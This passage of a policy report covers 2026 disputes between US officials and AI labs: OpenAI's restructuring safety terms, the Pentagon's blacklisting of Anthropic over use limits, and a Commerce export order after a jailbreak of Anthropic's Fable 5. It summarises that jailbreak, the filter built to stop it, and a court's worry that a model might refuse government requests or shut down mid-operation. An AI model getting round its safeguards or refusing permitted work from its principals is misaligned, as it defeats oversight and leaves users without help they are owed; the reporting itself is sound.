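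The complaint also suggests that the promised meetings and information were not enough. It accuses OpenAI of stonewalling and of answering subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are true, a written duty to keep the state informed did not give officials a clear view of what was going wrong inside the lab.

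### The dispute over the terms

Critics object most to the people who must enforce the safety terms. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. In 2025, *The Philadelphia Inquirer* quoted Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The newspaper also described the committee's power to stop a release, and Kolter's testimony about delayed models partly counters Weissman's claim.

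The committee's limited resources are another weakness. Its members are part-time, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". His description is hard to reconcile with terms that make a nonprofit committee responsible for safety oversight. OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face attack, according to the critics' review *OpenAI Report Card*, and the terms did not prevent the dissolution.

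The states' most specific demands have worked better. OpenAI had a year to find a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board, and it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the late October deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* suggests the appointment was a public relations move after the Hugging Face attack. The attack may well explain why OpenAI chose a safety researcher, but it had to fill the seat anyway.

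Jennings defended the deal when she announced it, saying that it "requires primacy for safety and security" and that she and Bonta had a continuing duty to hold OpenAI to its responsibilities. Their investigations support her claim about that duty. The documents do require OpenAI to put safety and security first, but the events of 2026 give reason to doubt that the company does so in its daily decisions.

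The two attorneys general lost their strongest leverage when they let the restructuring go ahead, but they may regain some of it if OpenAI goes public, which it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner. If the listing would reduce the rights of the nonprofit's special shares, the nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing, and Bonta's office could use that time to seek new terms or go to court.

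## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

In early 2026 the Pentagon used its power over Anthropic to try to remove the company's limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, whereas the attorneys general had used their power over OpenAI to add safety terms. Anthropic kept both limits and lost its Pentagon contract. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the government's punishment of the company was legal.

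### The two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used models called Claude Gov, under a usage policy with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. By January 2026 that policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). But the policy had always included the two limits.

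The case for the surveillance limit is that the law has not caught up with AI. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, pointed out that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. A powerful model could combine these records, which reveal little individually, into a full picture of almost anyone's life, and do this for millions of people at once.

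The limit on weapons covers those that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei supported partly autonomous weapons like the ones used in Ukraine, and wrote that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical" to national defence. He objected that today's models are too unreliable for such weapons. This limit could therefore lapse as models improve, while the limit on surveillance rests on a view of what a democracy should allow.

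Both limits were only contract terms. After delivering a model to the military's systems, Anthropic could not see what users typed, change the model or switch it off. If an office had used Claude to compile files on Americans, Anthropic would probably not have found out. The limits could still matter because government lawyers check planned uses against contracts, but compliance depended on the Pentagon's good faith.

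### From contract to ultimatum

The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a danger at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

The conflict began that September, in talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), officials asked for the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into all contracts for AI services.

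Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account by Anthropic's head of policy, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said the Pentagon had other suppliers, and that they would never have a veto over it. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, Hegseth would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry to meet defence needs.

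Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. They make more sense as bargaining tools, since Anthropic stood to lose from either if it refused. The government never used the Defense Production Act, so nobody knows whether the law could have forced Anthropic to change its terms or retrain a model.

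Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Agencies such as the Pentagon had six months to phase them out, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. About an hour later Hegseth told the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also barred anyone who did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic.

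The talks continued. On the morning of 4 March the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Later that day Anthropic received the letters confirming the designation. They were based on a risk assessment Michael had written on 2 March, in which he described Anthropic as an "unacceptable national security threat".

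### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument is that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide which lawful operations the military carries out. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank, filed the only outside brief for the government in the Washington appeal. It argues that a company cannot become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

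Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic denies that it ever wanted a part in operational decisions, and may have meant to offer flexibility. But Michael's account gives the argument some practical force, because a commander under attack could not rely on a phone call to San Francisco.

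The military had also come to depend on Claude. Michael said in May that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded" on one AI supplier and would never be again, according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. A supplier's limits on use are more serious when the military has no interchangeable supplier to switch to.

The Pentagon also argued that Anthropic might tamper with the model. In the March assessment, Michael wrote that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The government dropped this claim after Anthropic submitted evidence that it had no access to models once the military was running them. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly train a future version to follow the company's own moral judgements. At a hearing in July, they said that AI models were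 "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not inspect them as it would a piece of hardware (Huamani, 2026, *Judge*, Associated Press).

They were right that Anthropic's models are opaque, and many safety researchers would agree. But every supplier's models are opaque, and the government conceded that Anthropic's were no riskier than other "black box" models. The government's only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic in particular. Michael's main evidence was Anthropic's public criticism, its insistence on the two limits, and a question that one of its executives had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the punishment that Anthropic did not object to that use.

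### Anthropic's answer

Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the military to another supplier, and Anthropic's lawyers accepted that the Pentagon could cancel the company's contracts by ordinary means. The lawyers also argued that a saboteur would have quietly signed the Pentagon's terms and tampered with the model later, instead of arguing about the terms in public.

This mostly answers the argument about democratic control. If a supplier's conditions are unacceptable, the government can buy elsewhere without losing authority over the military. The argument also does not explain why a cloud company that sells to the army must stop selling unrelated services to Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no legal power to order that.

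Both sides also said the limits would change little in practice. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. Amodei knew of no case in which the limits had obstructed a military operation. If both were right, the Pentagon would have lost little by accepting the limits. It evidently cared more about the precedent, because other suppliers might then have asked for their own limits.

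### One dispute, two laws

Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic, and Anthropic had to challenge each use in a different court. The two laws define a supply-chain risk in similar but not identical ways.

| | Law of 2010 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Law of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| How | sabotage, malicious unwanted functions, or otherwise subverting a system | sabotage, malicious unwanted functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
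| Company's right to reply first | none in the statute | 30 days, except in an emergency |
| Court | federal district court in San Francisco | federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Latest ruling | illegal (27 August 2026) | legal (25 September 2026) |

On 26 March, Lin, who heard the San Francisco case, temporarily blocked the designation under the 2010 law, Trump's order to the agencies, and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic. The agency that buys technology for much of the government restored Claude a week later, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026).

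In August Lin ruled that all three measures were unlawful. Her most important finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still have won by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

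Lin decided that the government had not proved this. The limits had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude, and nobody had recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public. The punishment came a day after Amodei's statement. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's assessment cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found that the government had given Anthropic no chance to respond first, and that the 2010 law was meant to address covert sabotage by an enemy, not a supplier's open arguments about its terms.

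The D.C. Circuit was more receptive to the government. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military purchasing during an active conflict. On 25 September they ruled 2–1 that the designation was lawful.

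Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk. The majority reasoned that the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). In the majority's view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation. Katsas also raised the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model could shut down and cause a military operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

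Lin had examined one of these refusals and found it much less alarming. In 2025 Claude declined some requests from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

Differences in the laws' wording explain part of the disagreement. An American supplier fits the term "any person" more easily than "an adversary", and "manipulate" can cover more than "subvert". Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own statements about the law point to different threats. The examples before Congress in 2018 were a Russian antivirus company and two Chinese makers of telecoms equipment.

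The judges also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive, and the evidence is mixed. Hegseth threatened the designation on 24 February, two days before Amodei's statement, and tied it directly to the contract terms, which supports the majority's view. But Amodei had already criticised military uses of AI in a January essay, and his refusal of the terms cannot explain the ban on all business with Anthropic or the accompanying insults. Most likely, the refusal prompted the punishment and the public argument made it harsher.

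Party loyalty does not fully explain the split. President Biden appointed Lin, and Trump appointed both judges in the majority. But George H. W. Bush, also a Republican, appointed the dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson.

Both rulings could still change. On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), argued that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not ruled on the petition by mid-November. Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed three major panel rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). In San Francisco, the government appealed against Lin's March order, but both sides agreed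 to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. Huamani reported that the government was also expected to fight the August decision.

For now, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its own purchases and from the work contractors do for it. Other agencies can still use Claude, and defence contractors can use it in work for other customers. If the September ruling stands, a lab that refuses the Pentagon's terms will risk much more than losing the sale. CCIA, a trade group that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

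### What Anthropic kept and lost

Anthropic still has both limits nine months after the deadline, and it continued to criticise the government.

Anthropic lost the $200 million agreement, and the Pentagon told its offices to remove Claude within 180 days. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's measures. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", but Lin's order blocked most of them before that could happen. The government pointed out that the company's valuation had risen in the meantime.

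Anthropic was able to refuse partly because it had many other customers and officials still wanted its models. In April, weeks after the designation, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss the company's new Mythos model. News reports said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it. A smaller lab that sold mostly to the government might not have survived long enough to win in court.

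Before the talks failed, Anthropic offered to give up most of its other restrictions on military use. It might have done this for any customer as large as the Pentagon, since the work was valuable and Amodei wanted the military to use Claude. But the offer followed an explicit demand, so the Pentagon influenced Anthropic's policy more than the public refusal suggests.

Anthropic's firm stance also has less practical effect on safety than it appears to. Its limits now restrain very little military work, because the Pentagon is moving that work to other suppliers. Whether the military uses AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons depends more on the terms those suppliers accepted than on Anthropic's limits.

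### The terms that rivals accepted

Elon Musk's xAI accepted first. The news site Axios reported on 23 February, the day before Hegseth met Amodei, that xAI had agreed to let the military use its Grok model in classified systems for all lawful purposes. This gave Hegseth an alternative to cite, though not necessarily an equally good one.

OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the punishment. It said it shared Anthropic's two limits and had added a third, on high-stakes automated decisions about people. The contract wording it published was weaker than that description. It let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". It barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it forbade only what other rules already forbid. OpenAI answered that the contract referred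 to the laws and policies in force when it signed, so a later change would not loosen the limit.

Many users and some AI researchers objected, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Within days OpenAI and the Pentagon added a sentence saying that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The new text also covered personal data bought from commercial sources, which was the example Amodei had given. Because the added sentence bars only intentional surveillance, an analyst who collects Americans' data while looking for foreigners could say that the collection was accidental. The new text is still an improvement, and the government accepted it because of public criticism, even though it had just punished Anthropic for asking for something similar.

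OpenAI also kept some technical control. It said it would run its models in the cloud, keep its own safety filters on them, and involve staff with security clearances. Anthropic had a stricter contract but no way to see whether the Pentagon was keeping to it. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in the leaked internal post. OpenAI's arrangement could work better than a written promise if the filters are good and the company is willing to enforce them against its customer, but outsiders cannot check either condition.

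Google followed in April with a classified agreement that allowed "any lawful government purpose", according to the technology news site The Information. The agreement reportedly said the models were not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gave Google no right to veto lawful operations, and it required the company to help adjust its safety settings and filters if the government asked. A lab that must loosen its filters on request gives up more than a use restriction, because the same filters may also stop dangerous mistakes.

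| Lab | General rule | Limits on surveillance and weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Most lawful uses (its offer) | Two outright bans |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Ban on intentional domestic surveillance; weapons limit tied to existing rules |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose | Statement of intended use, with no veto |
| xAI | All lawful purposes | None reported |

The order of events suggests that the punishment weakened the other labs' position, since Google signed after seeing Anthropic punished for refusing. But Google and xAI might have accepted the terms anyway. Google had dropped its general pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025, a year before the ultimatum, and xAI had agreed before anyone was punished. Staff at the labs were less willing to comply. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and a group of 38 people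 from major AI companies warned Lin's court that the measures would discourage experts from discussing the technology's dangers.

Contractors outside the AI industry were also nervous. One source in the technology contracting business said in April that firms now feared losing work over their "past corporate decisions or public stances", Washington Technology reported. That fear may keep suppliers from proposing any limits on use.

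### The safety policy Anthropic changed that week

On 24 February, the day of Amodei's meeting with Hegseth, Anthropic published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles catastrophic risks from its models. Since 2023 the policy had committed Anthropic to stop training or releasing more capable models if it could not first put adequate safeguards in place. Under the new version, Anthropic no longer promised to do so regardless of what its rivals did. The new policy separated the steps the company would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take, and added a public list of safety goals and regular reports on risk.

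Anthropic gave several reasons. Tests often could not show clearly whether a model had become dangerous enough to trigger the stricter rules. Some of the strongest safeguards were probably beyond what any one company could achieve alone. The federal government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and had not passed the safety rules that Anthropic once hoped would bind everyone. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

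Critics replied that a promise to stop is only useful if it holds when stopping would hurt the company. Chris Painter of the evaluation group METR liked the plan for more public reporting but warned of a "frog-boiling" effect. Without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually and never reach a point where anyone had to act.

Some observers linked the policy change to the Pentagon's ultimatum. A person familiar with the matter told CNN that the two were unrelated, though Anthropic would want people to believe that whether or not it was true. The timing alone doesn't settle the question, because the Pentagon had been pressing the company since September. But Hegseth's published demands were about how the military could use Claude, while the policy covers when Anthropic may train and release new models, so weakening it gave the Pentagon nothing it had asked for. Two days later Amodei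 refused the Pentagon's demands, a decision that could have cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

So competition explains the revision better than the ultimatum, which probably did not cause it. The federal government contributed mainly by declining to set rules that would have held Anthropic's rivals to the same standard. Drafts of the policy from before September 2025 would be better evidence than the company's account.

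## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Commerce wanted a stronger safeguard, whereas the Pentagon, which had designated the company a supply-chain risk in March, wanted fewer limits on Claude. Commerce lifted the order after 18 days, once Anthropic had trained a new filter and promised to work more closely with the government.

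Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards, and Anthropic released it to the public on 9 June.

### How one letter switched off two models

American exporters normally check published regulations to see whether they need a licence to send an item to a particular country. With an is-informed letter, the Commerce Department can immediately require one company to get a licence, without publishing a rule. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the department doesn't need the State, Defense and Energy departments to sign off on these letters (S&P Global, 2026).

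Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on two legal powers described in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A 2018 law lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation also lets it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick named that risk in his letter, according to Reuters reporter Freifeld. Anthropic complained that evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that he gave no specific details of the concern.

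Both powers existed before, but Lutnick used them in new ways.

| | Earlier practice | June letter |
|---|---|---|
| What Commerce controls | A model's weights, under a 2025 rule that the Trump administration chose not to enforce | The model itself |
| Using software over the internet | Not an export, according to Commerce opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 | An export |
| Who needs a licence under the military intelligence rule | Exporters whose goods may reach certain countries | Anthropic, for any foreign person anywhere |

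The last two changes together forced the shutdown. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even if that person works in California. Once remote use also counted, every answer Fable 5 gave to a foreigner needed a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that many people also use Claude through other companies' software. An American customer's account could therefore easily have foreign employees using it. The order took effect at once, and Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

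The order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff, so some of the people best placed to repair the safeguard may have been legally barred from using the model for the first two weeks.

### From a phone call to an order

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about another subject, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Jassy did so that day and added that the hacking abilities of all frontier models worried him. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials.

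The two sides disagree about the next few hours. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and mentioned a "national security threat" without explaining it. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and he refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* Mythos). A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem.

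*The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) fits both versions fairly well. Officials said they had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA) and believed they had proof. Cai and Haslett report that Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model, and that Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

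Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m. President Trump had personally authorised the restriction, according to Quartz (2026). The sequence resembles a Chinese regulatory interview followed by enforcement, but Chinese antitrust regulators give a company time to submit corrections, while Anthropic had only a few hours.

### From the order to its withdrawal

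Anthropic's senior technical staff travelled to Washington that weekend. Herrera and Nolan write that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday 16 June. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model.

On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic described the approved organisations as American ones that run and defend critical infrastructure. In his letter, Lutnick cited "significant progress" and reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

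Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI (now CAISSI), tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In a letter seen by Reuters and summarised in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), he said Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or if circumstances changed.

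Anthropic published a more detailed list of what it would do:

- give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards before a broad release;
- investigate serious jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards) quickly and tell officials about them;
- provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- work towards a voluntary testing standard for all frontier labs.

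Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's designation but did not challenge this order in court, although it had a plausible case. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, did sue. Anthropic probably had more to gain from a settlement, because its best product was offline, it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a new filter cost far less than a long court case would have. In the designation dispute, by contrast, the Pentagon had asked Anthropic to give up a principle.

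### How much safer the filter made Fable 5

The case for the order is that it produced a repair, a government test and new promises in under three weeks. Few other forms of pressure on labs have produced a specific technical safeguard so quickly. The danger was also real. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* argued that if Fable 5's safeguards were easy to get around, the national security risk could be large enough to justify intervention in any other technology.

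But the repair probably prevented little harm. Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. A minor jailbreak only unblocks requests within this safety margin, while a "universal" one unlocks a whole class of harmful abilities. Anthropic considers the jailbreak Amazon found minor. With it, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

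The repair's design also limits its value, because when the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic found could identify the same flaws. A determined user may get much the same help from that model, while Fable 5 now rejects more of programmers' ordinary debugging requests.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, also thought the government's response was out of proportion. CAISI reportedly found that the safeguard was already extraordinarily strong, which also suggests that an emergency order was unnecessary. However, the public knows of that finding only through Anthropic. In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to a Wall Street Journal story described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit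 at the Worst Possible Time*.

The promises could matter more than the filter. Government testers who see a model's safeguards before release can find weaknesses before millions of people use it. Anthropic also set up round-the-clock monitoring of jailbreak reports and a programme through which outside researchers can submit them. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a way to score a jailbreak's severity by asking four questions:

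1. How much does it add to what existing tools can do?
2. How many kinds of attack does it help with?
3. How much work does it take to turn it into an attack?
4. How easily can someone find it?

Amazon's finding would score low on the first question. Anthropic helped write the questions after the dispute, so that score would not be an independent verdict, but officials had no agreed scale in June. The order very likely prompted this work, since the company presents the scale as a response to the episode. The order had less influence on the testing promises because Anthropic had worked with officials for ten weeks on a government plan for early access to new models.

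### Whether officials singled Anthropic out

Critics saw the order as another punishment for a company the administration disliked. Dean Ball, a former Trump AI adviser, wrote in a post that he could not tell whether it was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). EFF, a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in the Pentagon case, objected that other models with similar hacking abilities faced no export controls.

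Some officials' comments support the critics, because they concern Anthropic's manner, which has nothing to do with whether its filter works. One official told Axios that "Everybody said Anthropic was a bad actor" (*They screwed us*, 2026). A source familiar with the administration's thinking said the dispute might end with an "attitude fix", after which "everyone feels safe, secure and happy".

Other evidence suggests that officials were worried about Mythos before Amazon called. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get access to an earlier version of Mythos. Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China, according to a Washington Post story that Herrera and Nolan summarise. Anthropic cut the firm off soon after officials asked, but the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls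 before Fable 5 came out. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) also reports suspicions that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos, although Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with it.

These worries explain why the 26 June letter gave Lutnick the power to decide which organisations could use Mythos 5. The jailbreak cannot explain this, because officials who cared only about Fable 5's safeguard would have had no reason to control access to Mythos 5. Amazon's report was probably the occasion for controls that parts of the government already wanted.

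The administration also put pressure on Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, which said on 26 June that it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. Because OpenAI complied, officials had no need to issue an order like the one Anthropic received. Most likely, the security concern was genuine and distrust of Anthropic made officials act faster and more harshly. Some senior officials wanted the dispute to end. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed Commerce to help restore access, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

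A White House official defended the order by telling Axios that "our hands were tied", and Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Kessler told Congress that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another part of Commerce, CAISI. The government had tested Fable 5 before its release and, according to a source close to Anthropic, had not objected then. Less than a day passed between Jassy's call to Bessent and the demand to take the models down, so any new evaluation must have been brief.

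Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress wanted to see the evidence, and on 18 June they sent Lutnick 12 questions, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether other public models had the same ability, whether Commerce had judged all models by the same standard, and whether it had followed the public notice process that the 2018 law requires for emerging technologies. Kessler partly answered the last question in July, when he testified that Commerce had not formally consulted other agencies and did not have to.

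### The defenders' complaint

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter from nearly 150 security leaders asking the administration to reverse the order. The signatories argued that programmers need the best models to find and fix flaws before attackers do. They wrote that Fable 5's protections were already so strict that security workers had joked about them on launch day. Defense One (2026) reports that they recommended making AI rules through a democratic process, with advice from industry and academia, and enforcing them openly with "appropriate time given to remediate".

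In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Stamos said the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research". That overstates the result, since approved defenders regained access to Mythos 5 after two weeks and Anthropic's other models never went offline. Fable 5 had been public for only four days, so few organisations could have come to rely on it.

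Defenders outside the United States have a stronger complaint. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating to restore Mythos 5 to its international partners, although many of them protect systems that Americans also use. In Britain, according to the MP Al Carns, the people who lost Fable 5 included researchers and staff at hospitals and businesses. European politicians concluded that they could not depend on a tool that Washington could switch off overnight.

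The same problem affects every safeguard in this area. Someone repairing a program and someone planning to attack it both need to know where the flaw is, so a filter often cannot distinguish their requests. An official who judges a filter only by what gets through will push a lab to block more, which harms defenders most.

### The voluntary review

Ten days before the export order, on 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process. Labs could give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. The executive order divided the testing among several agencies, including the NSA and the cyber defence agency CISA, instead of giving CAISI the central role.

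An administration official accused Anthropic of failing to "honor" this order. But Anthropic released Fable 5 only a week after Trump signed the order, so giving 30 days' notice under the new process would have delayed the model until July. Anthropic had told the government the planned release date several times, and says it had explicit approval. CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that British and American testers had both examined the model before its release.

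OpenAI went through a smoother process, but not a much clearer one. The company called the limited release of GPT-5.6 a "short-term step" while it worked with officials on a repeatable process. Altman wrote that it "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". Anthropic asked for rules written into law and applied equally to every frontier lab. Both companies objected mainly to inconsistency, because neither could tell in advance which models officials would hold back or for how long.

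In early August, White House cyber officials invited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to review a draft of the testing framework. The White House had not published how labs would submit models, how officials would test them or what would happen after a bad result, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). Tucker's *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (2026) reported that many details were still confidential later that week.

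Officials have a fair reason to keep some of the benchmarks secret. Labs that know the exact questions can train a model to pass them without making it safer, and hackers could learn from a detailed test of hacking ability. But officials could keep the questions secret and still publish the abilities they test for, the level that triggers a delay and the time a lab has to respond. Until they do, outsiders cannot tell whether two labs with equally dangerous models get the same treatment.

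The process is also less voluntary than its name suggests. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in Trump's order. A person familiar with the June dispute told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime".

### CAISSI and the White House

A voluntary system depends heavily on whether labs and the public trust the tester. CAISSI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute has been standing in since.

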